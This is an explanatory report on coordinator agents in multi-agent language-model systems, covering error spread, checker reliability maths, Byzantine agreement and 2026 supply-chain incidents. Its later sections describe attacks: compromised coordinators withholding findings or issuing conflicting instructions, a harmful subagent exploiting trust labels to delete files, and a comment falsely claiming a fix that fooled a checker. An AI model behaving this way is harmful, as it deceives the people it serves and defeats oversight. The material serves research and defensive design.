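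Dividing the work can also reduce overload, as long as the workers keep the details in their own contexts. *OrchBench* (2026), which evaluates plans for agent teams in a simulation, compared teams with a single agent at different context limits. At 16,000 tokens, teams scored an average of 0.302 higher on quality because the single agent had to compress its notes repeatedly. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage was only 0.007, and the single agent did better in 82% of cases. Teams kept a large advantage only on the biggest problems, which had 100 subtasks. For a job the size of the research assistant's, a large context window may remove much of this benefit, while the risk of the coordinator making a mistake remains.

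The coordinator's own reasoning can also take up space in its context. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* tested models as coordinators of seven workers on 679 tasks. GPT-5 took the right step 25.1% of the time when set to reason at length and 30.2% when set to reason briefly, which also used about 69% fewer tokens. A version of Qwen3-Max reached 41.3% with its reasoning turned off. The researchers call this a "reasoning trap" and suggest that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the workers' reports and its instructions.

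But long histories can't explain every failure in that test. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 92% at the first step to 22% at the second, when it still had very little to read. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 44% of the tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate much better.

### When the team has the right answer and doesn't use it

A coordinator can also receive a correct report and reject it. If four workers repeat the wrong tax date and one reports the right one, the coordinator may assume the lone report is the mistake. *OrchestraBench* cites results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as evidence of how much teams lose this way. At least one agent was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the team scored 87.4%.

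The figures come from *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and describe a team without a coordinator. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) proposed answers and voted until they agreed. The model that won the vote then read all the answers and wrote the final one. The study therefore shows that a group can lose a correct answer without a hub, but it doesn't measure how often a coordinator would lose one.

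The team still slightly outscored its best member, Gemini, which got 85.9% on its own, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. The eight-point gap to 95.5% also overstates what better coordination could achieve, because some of it probably came from lucky guesses that no method could have picked out. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time.

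Other losses were avoidable. At least one model had the right answer in 64% of the team's errors, and in 31% of those cases two or more did. One question asked how many of six stars a telescope's instrument could detect. Claude correctly ruled out a star that was bright enough to overwhelm the detector, but the team chose a more detailed answer with the wrong total. When agents could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. An opinion can therefore gain influence just by coming first, which is a risk when a coordinator announces its view before the workers report.

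### Mistakes by hubs that nobody appointed

The spread model also applies to large open networks. When links run both ways, ρ is at least the square root of the largest degree, because the biggest hub and its neighbours form a star inside the network. The largest hub in the 10,000-node scale-free network described earlier has 464 links, so ρ is at least 21.5. If β were 0.01, an error could keep circulating around that hub unless agents corrected more than about 21% of false beliefs per round. With the same β, correcting just over 2% per round would stop the error in the research assistant's star.

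Many hubs only send information out, though. The market-data agent's customers read its prices but never send any back, so a wrong price doesn't circulate between them and the hub. But if 5,000 customers read the price and each has a 0.3 probability of using it without checking, the error still reaches about 1,500 of them in one step. As with the chain, ρ doesn't measure any of this damage.

Few simulations of such networks use realistic agents. *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks* (Banerjee, 2026) compares 150-node networks and concludes that hubs make errors worse, but the evidence is weak. The simulated agents exchange numbers with random noise added, and the noise enters at every node, not just at the hubs. The random graph also averages about 22 links per node, against about 8 in the scale-free network, so it may perform better only because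 it has more links.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. The researchers recorded how four language models chose between two words after successes and failures in matching a partner's choice, then simulated 10,000 agents that behaved the same way. All the agents started out using the same word. The researchers then replaced some of them with agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to convert the rest.

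In a scale-free network with an exponent of 2.5, the median share of stubborn agents needed was 3% when they were the best-connected agents, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest links. Hubs had far more influence than ordinary agents, but a single hub wasn't enough, since 3% of this network is 300 agents. The experiment also tested conventions, where neither word is correct. A false price may be harder to establish because agents can check it against other evidence. A hub that makes an honest mistake can also correct it, whereas the stubborn agents never changed their position.

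The harm hubs do also depends on which agents fill that role. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of 100 language-model agents form connections while answering questions and debating. Larger or newer models became the most central in some settings, but in others the agents' assigned roles put weaker models at the centre. True evidence spread well through networks with strong models at the centre, while networks that favoured weaker models amplified false claims.

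The researchers then changed how strongly popular agents attracted further links. Strengthening this effect made answers more accurate when the central agents were the stronger models, and weakening it helped when the central agents were the weaker ones. The experiment can't show how often weak agents would become hubs on their own, because its rules offered agents of the more prominent type as partners more often. But the results are a reason to worry about the market-data agent, which customers chose partly because it was cheap and partly because so many others already used it.

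## How a coordinator catches its workers' mistakes

The position that lets a coordinator spread its own errors also lets it catch its workers' errors. Suppose the worker on retail prices reports the price of a whole battery as the price per kilowatt-hour, which makes the figure ten times too high. The worker on lithium reports material costs per kilowatt-hour. Neither worker can notice the mismatch, but the coordinator reads both reports, spots it and sends the first worker back to check. A team is better off with a coordinator if the coordinator catches more mistakes of this kind than it adds.

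### Teams with and without a checker

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 260 configurations with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. They gave single agents and teams the same average text budget. The "independent" teams combined the results of three workers without checking them. The "centralised" teams had a coordinator that could direct three workers for up to five rounds and check their results. The table shows the average share of tasks completed.

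| Tasks | Single agent | Independent workers | Workers with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Teams with a coordinator outperformed independent workers on five of the six sets, but they clearly outperformed a single agent only on financial analysis. Financial questions are easy to split, since one worker can study revenue while another studies costs. In the crafting tasks, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. Dividing that work hurt every kind of team, and a coordinator recovered only part of the loss. The last two rows are less certain because each rests on only 20 tasks.

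The paper reports that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, relative to a single agent. These figures come from analysing the text in the records of runs, which can include errors that never reach the final answer.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time and no team could fail more than about 1.9 times as often. Dividing each team's overall failure rate by the single agent's gives a task-level factor of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. Those overall rates match the averages of the table's first four rows. Averaging all six rows instead gives factors of 1.14 and 1.03. By either calculation, the coordinator made much less difference to task failures than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

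Kim and colleagues also found that trace-level amplification did not predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as overhead. This test was weak, however, because they used one amplification figure per kind of team across all sets of tasks. The analysis could therefore hardly separate amplification from other differences between the kinds of team.

Checking also takes extra turns of reasoning. A single agent used an average of 7.2 turns, while a centralised team used 27.7. This increase is the 285% overhead mentioned earlier, which therefore counts turns, not only messages. The overhead was 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and some direct links between workers. Because the text budget was fixed, more turns left less room for reasoning in each.

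Agents can also check work without a hub. In the mesh teams, where all the agents debated one another's answers, the overall success rate was 47.7%, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams. Trace-level amplification was higher in the mesh teams than in the centralised ones, at 7.8, but less than half that of the independent teams. These results are stronger evidence for checking work than for having a single agent do the checking.

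Coordinators reduced omissions more than arithmetic errors. Agents working alone left out needed context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams and 11.2% in meshes. Arithmetic that drifted away from the right value fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%, in both kinds of team. A coordinator can easily see that a report lacks something the plan asked for, but it has to redo the sum to find a rounding error.

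A coordinator may not need to be the strongest model in the team. On the web-browsing tasks, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies and tried each model as the coordinator. All three pairs scored higher, by 2 to 5 percentage points, when the weak model coordinated and the strong model did the workers' tasks. With only 100 tasks, differences of that size could be due to chance, though all three favored the same arrangement.

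The main experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models on the same web-browsing tasks. Teams with a coordinator completed 44% to 48% of the tasks, compared with 34% to 45% for single agents and 35% to 40% for independent teams. The advantage over unchecked workers therefore held for somewhat newer models, at least on web-browsing tasks.

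### Planting a faulty worker

Kim and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, whereas Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty on purpose in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. One of their methods rewrites an agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but introduces subtle errors. The other corrupts the agent's messages without changing the agent itself, by default altering 20% of the lines or sentences in every message.

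The researchers tested six existing systems on writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating text, and judging text quality. Two systems were linear (agents work in a chain), two were flat (agents talk to one another as equals), and two were hierarchical (one agent is above the others). The table shows which agent was faulty, which agent produced the final output, and how far the average score fell.

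| Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gave the final output | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A debater; a solver | A judge; a critic | 5.5 |
| Flat | An assistant; a programmer | A user; an AI assistant | 10.5 |
| Linear | A code engineer; a coder | A test engineer; a tester | 23.7 |

The paper's summary gives these drops as percentages, but they are points on a scale from 0 to 100. Relative to the original scores, the drops are about 9%, 17% and 39%.

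The second and third columns show that, in the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, and the judge or critic above it worked normally. The small drop therefore shows that a hierarchy can tolerate a faulty worker when its hub works normally, but not that it can tolerate a faulty hub.

Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question. In one of the hierarchical systems, for example, two debaters argue over one problem and the judge chooses between them. In the research assistant, each worker studies a different part of the question. If the worker on subsidies invents a scheme, the coordinator has no second report on subsidies to compare it with. Some of the protection that Huang and colleagues credit to hierarchy may therefore come from having more than one agent work on the same problem.

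In smaller tests in the same paper, faults in higher-level agents did more damage than faults in lower-level ones. MetaGPT, a chain of agents modelled on a software company, scored 50.0 on coding problems when every agent worked normally. It scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which passes work to the engineer. Camel, a pair of agents, scored 62.2 when both worked normally, 29.3 when the agent that follows instructions was faulty, and 25.3 when the agent that gives them was faulty.

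AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems, showed a larger effect in one test. When Huang and colleagues rewrote only the solver's instructions, it solved 16% of the arithmetic problems. Rewriting both the solver's and the critic's instructions reduced this to 14%, while rewriting both the solver's and the planner's reduced it to 2%. The test had only 50 problems, and they didn't test a faulty planner on its own. Still, the result points in the same direction as the injection tests described earlier, in which an error at the hub spread much further than one at a worker.

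They also compared a star of one leader and three workers with a four-agent mesh on the arithmetic problems. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on how they introduced the errors, and the mesh's fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. The star's score fell less, but with 50 problems the difference is only one or two answers.

The main results come from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the newer of which dates from 2024. The ranking also held beyond those two, since hierarchical systems lost least with Llama 3.1 (9 and 21 points under the two methods, against 35 to 62 for the other structures). Better models may catch more errors, but they may also make errors that are harder to catch. Rewriting an agent's instructions lowered team performance by an average of 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to GPT-4o's greater skill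 at following orders to make subtle mistakes.

### Two remedies

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the weaker structures. Their "Challenger" adds instructions that let every agent question what other agents send. Their "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The table gives results for Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents that write and test code. Its normal score is 76.2.

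| How the coder was made faulty | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Using both remedies against rewritten instructions recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Used alone, the Inspector recovered 95% of the loss in one case and 76% in the other, while the Challenger recovered 83% and 88%. These separate results matter more for team design because the Inspector handles every message and so becomes a new hub that the team depends on, while the Challenger adds no hub. For code, which agents can check without knowing the whole plan, most of the benefit was available without a central checker.

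### When a coordinator is worth its own failures

A simple calculation shows how reliable a coordinator has to be. Suppose a job has n parts, each done by a different worker, and one wrong part is enough to spoil the answer. Each worker makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the others. All n parts are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a team without a checker fails with probability

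1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now add a coordinator that finds and corrects each mistake with probability d. A given part is still wrong at the end with probability p(1 − d), which takes the place of p in the formula. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives this version, which assumes that the checker never causes a failure itself. Suppose instead that the coordinator ruins the job with probability q, whether by crashing, misreading the question or losing a report. The team then fails with probability

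q + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ]

The first term covers jobs that the coordinator ruins. The second covers jobs in which the coordinator works but misses at least one mistake.

In the research assistant example, suppose n = 5, p = 0.05, d = 0.8 and q = 0.05. Without the coordinator, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. With the coordinator, each part is wrong at the end with probability 0.01, and the team fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 0.10. The coordinator cuts the failure rate by more than half, even though it fails as often as any worker.

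The advantage ends when the two probabilities are equal. Solving for q gives the break-even value

q* = 1 − [(1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d))]ⁿ

which is about 0.19 here. When mistakes are rare, q* is close to npd, the average number of mistakes the coordinator catches per job. In this case npd is 5 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.20. A coordinator that catches one mistake in every five jobs is therefore worth having only if it ruins fewer than about one job in five.

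The break-even value varies a good deal with the team and the task, as the table shows. The coordinator's failure rate is 0.05 in every row.

| Workers | Worker error | Detection rate | Failure without checker | Failure with coordinator | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
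| 5 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

A coordinator is most useful when workers are unreliable or numerous. In the third row, the workers are so reliable that the coordinator makes the team slightly worse. As models improve, a coordinator therefore becomes less useful as a checker unless it improves too, although a team may still need one to plan.

Banu warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as measurements of n or d in this kind of model. In the model, a team of n unchecked workers can fail at most n times as often as one worker. The independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested had three workers, so their limit would be 3, and the factor of 17.2 must measure something else.

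The calculation also shows that a coordinator can be the most common cause of failure in a team that would do worse without it. The studies that attributed 18–29% or 67.7% of failures to coordinators measured shares of failed runs, not q. In the first row of the table, the coordinator causes about half of all failures even though it is no worse than any single worker, because it has removed most of the workers' mistakes. If it caused 67.7% of failures, q would be about 0.09, still well below the break-even value.

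### Where the assumptions fail

The formula uses a single detection rate, but some mistakes are much easier to find than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that language models noticed 70% to 94% of contradictions in a chain of reasoning but only 30% to 68% of omissions. This seems to conflict with the large reduction in omissions that Kim and colleagues found. A likely explanation is that their coordinators could compare the workers' reports with a plan, whereas a model reading a single argument has no list of what the argument should include.

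Even two reviews may catch fewer than 80% of mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. At those rates, the break-even value for the research assistant falls from 0.19 to about 0.11 with the same-model pair and 0.14 with the mixed pair. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than just a different one.

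Claims in the work under review can also mislead a checker. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that rejected a faulty program but accepted it after reading a claim in a code comment that the bug had been fixed. All six systems they studied could be misled in this way. A worker that reports "I checked these prices twice" may likewise make its coordinator less likely to catch its mistakes.

The workers' mistakes may not be independent either. Suppose all five workers rely on the same flawed database, so that they are always right or wrong together. An unchecked team then fails only 5% of the time, instead of 23%. If the coordinator catches the shared mistake 80% of the time, the team fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. That is slightly worse than having no coordinator, and the coordinator's break-even failure probability is only 0.04. Its detection rate would probably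 fall as well, since five reports that share a mistake don't contradict one another.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use this distinction to test six kinds of team, including a hierarchy, by giving false information either to every agent that receives a shared input or to one agent only. They also use their model of how errors spread to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without the search but required 16% more text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an error can stay local if the coordinator compares workers' reports with independent evidence. It recommends deliberately corrupting one worker's input to see whether the coordinator can tell conflicting evidence from missing or late evidence.

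Shared mistakes also make agreement a poor guide to what needs checking. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates how often the majority is wrong when nine workers vote yes or no on the same question. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, and without shared failures the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. That rises to 11.57% of all cases if the workers share bad evidence in one case in ten and each is then wrong 80% of the time.

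When a coordinator has time to check only about a quarter of the cases, the best ones to check depend on how often bad evidence misleads its workers. Checking the close votes is best if it misleads each worker 80% of the time. But at 90%, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and checking the close votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, compared with 9.41% from checking at random. Choosing the cases where a check is expected to help most, starting with the unanimous ones, lowers the error rate to 6.73%.

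The most damaging case is a checker that fails together with the workers. If Krishnamaneni's verifier is normally wrong 2% of the time but always wrong when the workers share bad evidence, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without any checks. A coordinator that uses the same model and search results as its workers could come close to this case. Choosing a different model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song notes that on one leaderboard in that research, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

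Finally, the formula assumes that a coordinator never rejects good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured the effect of such false alarms on coding agents. GPT-5.6 completed 44% of its chains of tasks without a supervisor and 60% with a perfect one. False alarms removed up to 14 points of that 16-point gain. For GPT-6 Astra, they removed up to 11 points of a 15-point gain. A false alarm can waste a worker's effort, and in a small share of cases the unnecessary revision breaks something that worked. An estimate of q should therefore include good answers that the coordinator spoils.

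These experiments and calculations all concern small teams. A hub in an open network may catch far fewer mistakes, because nobody asked it to look for them. The market-data agent sees its customers' requests but not their reports, so it can't notice that one of them has confused two units. It can check its own prices before it publishes them, and one such check could protect thousands of customers. But customers can't assume that it does, whereas the builder of a team can instruct the coordinator to check and then measure how often it succeeds.

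## When an adversary controls a hub

An attacker who controls the research assistant's coordinator can choose what to damage, whereas an accidental mistake could affect any part of the answer. Suppose the attacker wants to hide a sharp rise in one manufacturer's prices. If the coordinator accidentally lost one of the five reports, there would be only a one in five chance that it was the report on retail prices. The attacker can remove the finding about the price rise every time and keep everything else, so the answer still looks complete.

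Withholding information in this way is harder to notice than a crash. The worker gets confirmation that its report arrived, the user gets an answer, and no time limit expires.

The attacker can also give workers conflicting instructions. It might tell the worker handling retail prices to leave out sales tax, and tell the worker handling subsidies that the prices include it. The workers can't compare these instructions because they have no link to each other.

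### The coordinator's permissions

A coordinator often has permissions that its workers lack. It may be the only agent that can spend the user's money, send email or open customer records. An attacker who controls the worker assigned to lithium can falsify one report, but one who controls the coordinator can also buy things, send files to strangers, or give a worker access to data that the job doesn't need.

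An attacker can sometimes use these permissions without controlling the coordinator. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems built from eight models and three agent frameworks. In each task, a coordinator worked with four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The subagents could change files only with the coordinator's authority.

In one task, the user wanted to free up disk space with a cleaning tool that secretly deleted too much. The coordinator saw a label that wrongly placed an outside subagent in the coordinator's own model family. It let that subagent run the tool and had another subagent check the result only after the files were gone. Across all the tests, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the coordinator obtained the harmful subagent's response.

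When another subagent contradicted the harmful advice, the coordinator still followed it or let the harmful subagent act in an average of 72.0% of cases, with a range of 48% to 100% across systems. However, the benchmark lists only 760 runs of this kind among 27,826, so the average seems to rest on the few runs in which a contradiction arose. The rate also doesn't measure actual harm. Kimi-K3 had a rate of 92.0% but the lowest score for harm at the end of a run.

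Consulting more subagents wasn't enough to prevent the problem. When the coordinator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing permissions and memory between agents may protect a system more durably than filtering prompts alone. But moving a permission away from the coordinator helps only if the coordinator can't trigger the same action just by sending another agent a request. If the research assistant had a separate email worker that sent whatever the coordinator asked it to, an attacker who controlled the coordinator could still send out the customer file. Limiting the email worker to addresses that the user had approved would prevent the attacker from sending the file anywhere else.

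### A commander and two lieutenants

Workers with links to one another could compare their instructions. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out when such comparisons can succeed. They imagined a commander who orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who sends false messages. The loyal ones need a procedure that meets two conditions:

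- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

No procedure can guarantee both conditions for one commander and two lieutenants if any one of the three might be a traitor. The table shows two situations lieutenant 1 might be in.

| Traitor | Commander's order to lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2's report to lieutenant 1 |
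|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "The commander told me to retreat" |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "The commander told me to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages whether the traitor is lieutenant 2 or the commander. If the traitor is lieutenant 2, lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander's order to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two cases apart, so it must also attack when the commander is the traitor.

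Lieutenant 2 has the same problem when the commander is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 receives an order to retreat and hears that lieutenant 1 was ordered to attack. Lieutenant 2 can't rule out that the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 is lying, so lieutenant 2 must retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a traitor can keep answering just as a loyal general would in the other situation.

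A coordinator with two workers could create the same confusion by telling one to report prices in euros and the other in dollars. If the workers compared instructions, each would know that either the coordinator or the other worker was lying, but not which. Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement is no easier, since the three generals can't guarantee even that they attack at roughly the same time.

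### Why f liars require 3f + 1 participants

The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating three of the nine. If one of the three was a traitor, only three of the nine simulated generals would be traitors, so the procedure would still work. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for any number of traitors f, so coping with them takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

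Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report their orders honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. A traitor gains nothing by staying silent, because the lieutenants treat a missing order as an order to retreat.

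This protection requires many more messages. A commander with three lieutenants normally sends three messages, but the procedure takes nine. Coping with two traitors takes seven generals and 156 messages, whereas the commander would normally send six.

It also requires links that a star doesn't have. The research assistant has six agents, more than the four needed to tolerate one traitor, but its workers can reach one another only through the coordinator. Lamport and colleagues point out that no procedure can guarantee agreement between two loyal lieutenants if every route between them runs through a traitor, so adding workers to the star doesn't help. Lamport's procedure needs a full mesh when there are exactly 3f + 1 participants.

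### What signatures change

A general can lie about what another said because nobody can check the claim. Digital signatures let other agents verify who wrote a message without being able to forge or alter it. If the commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders. Both then have proof that the commander is a traitor and can follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. A treacherous lieutenant can't frame a loyal commander, because it can't forge a second order with the commander's signature.

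Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit, so three generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is possible with any number of traitors, provided the loyal generals can reach one another without going through a traitor. Signatures therefore don't protect the research assistant from a treacherous coordinator, which can refuse to pass on the workers' signed messages.

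Signatures also don't show whether a message is true. If the coordinator signs the same harmful order for every worker and they all obey, both conditions hold. Lamport and colleagues likewise note that when a sensor is faulty, their procedures can ensure that every computer uses the same reading, but not that the reading is right. An attacker who steals the coordinator's signing key can also sign orders that the workers will accept as genuine.

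A coordinator has good reasons to send different orders to different workers, so a difference alone doesn't show that an adversary controls it. The workers on lithium and subsidies, for example, should receive different questions. Workers can usefully compare only the instructions that should be identical, such as the currency and the dates to cover. A builder could put these shared instructions in a separate signed message that every worker receives.

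### Persuasion from the centre

The proofs assume that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, but language models may change their answers when another agent argues confidently. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from social science to estimate how far one stubborn agent can shift a group's beliefs. In this model, each honest agent's final belief is a weighted average of the beliefs its neighbours express, with weight ψ, and its own initial belief, with weight 1 − ψ.

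The result is simplest for a stubborn hub. Each worker hears only the hub, so the hub's opinion makes up a share ψ of the worker's final belief. The hub never changes its mind, so its opinion makes up all of its own. In a star of N agents, the hub's share of the average belief is therefore

[1 + (N − 1)ψ]/N

A stubborn agent in a mesh has less influence, because the others also listen to one another. A stubborn worker in a star has even less, since it can reach the other workers only through an honest hub. The table gives the attacker's calculated share when ψ is 0.5 and each agent weights all its neighbours equally, followed by the success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in real teams.

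| Attacker's position | Calculated share, 6 agents | Calculated share, 51 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Any agent in a mesh | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Worker in a star | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Adding honest agents dilutes a dishonest worker's influence but hardly affects a dishonest hub's. As the team grows, the hub's share approaches ψ, while the other two shares approach zero. An attacker in a mesh can gain influence by persuading the other agents to give its messages more weight, but a hub doesn't need to, because its workers receive messages only from it.

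The measured rates come from experiments in which six models (including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer. Using only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, they measured how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. This rate and the calculated share measure different things, and 0.5 is only an example value for ψ, so the close match is partly luck. The order of the three positions is more reliable and held across the models.

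A real coordinator might do better or worse than 0.65. The hub in this experiment joined the discussion as a peer, could not assign work, and argued for the same answer to everyone. An attacker with a coordinator's authority could send each worker a different message. But the agents in the experiment had only their own judgement to rely on, and a worker with a good source for its figures might be harder to persuade.

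### Taking over many hubs in a large network

An attacker in a large open network may need to control many hubs to change what most agents do. Passaro and colleagues also ran their 10,000-agent word-choice simulations, based on four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), on a network with much more evenly spread links. The table compares the median share of committed agents, which never change their word, needed to overturn the convention in each network.

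| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five links, but a few had as many as 100. In the nearly even network, 84% had four or five. Position mattered much less in the nearly even network, and an attacker needed about two and a half times as many hubs, though the network was slightly easier to convert with randomly placed agents. It also averaged 4.8 links per agent, compared with 8.6 in the uneven network, so unevenness may not explain the whole difference.

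In the uneven network, the 2.5% of agents with at least 36 links averaged about 55 links each, which gave them about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents would also have about 16% of the link ends, and the 35% with the fewest links would have about 16% or 17%. The committed agents therefore needed about the same share of link ends in all three cases, and hubs provided that share with the fewest agents.

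This pattern partly reflects how the simulation works. It picks a random link at each step and lets the agents at both ends interact, so an agent with 50 links interacts ten times as often as one with five. A real hub might have many followers but little contact with them, or a platform might show the hub's posts to far more agents than the hub is linked to.

Overturning a convention never took more committed agents when they were placed at hubs than when they were placed at random, but the number needed varied widely with the model and the pair of words. In six of the nine pairs tested in one direction with Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough, wherever they were placed. In 15 of the conditions tested, all with Llama, the original convention collapsed without any committed agents. Another 27 conditions required at least 95% of the population to be committed.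 The medians therefore don't predict how any particular network would respond.

The task was also much simpler than most agents' work. It had only two options, and each simulated agent remembered only its last five interactions. An agent that could remember which suppliers had misled it, or stop dealing with them, might be harder to convert.

### Documented compromises in 2026

The best-documented cases from 2026 involve software and services that many agents share, rather than an attacker taking over a coordinator. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone on the Internet could read and change the database behind Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The database held access keys for 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for other services.

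With those keys, an outsider could have posted as any agent, including the most popular ones. In the simulations, an attacker had to take over about 260 hubs separately, but one badly configured database would have let an attacker take over every hub on Moltbook at once. An outsider could also have changed posts that thousands of agents read. Wiz confirmed this by editing one.

Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, three days after the forum opened. The first repair blocked access to the keys within two hours, but outsiders could still edit posts for another 75 minutes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the exposed data before the repairs.

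An attacker might not have needed the database, because Wiz found no limit on how many agents one person could register. Wiz also found that about 17,000 owners were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. In the simulations, agents with few links had to make up a much larger share of the network than hubs did, but such agents may cost almost nothing to create.

The second case involved LiteLLM, open-source software that lets programs use many companies' models through one interface. On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code designed to steal passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services. LiteLLM reported that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and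 reports more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure for the time is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the index.

Many users received the malicious versions automatically. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Some users may not have chosen LiteLLM themselves, because other agent software installed it for them. The 119,000 downloads aren't a count of victims, because one organisation's automated tests can download the same package many times. LiteLLM's official image for running a shared server used fixed versions of its components and wasn't affected.

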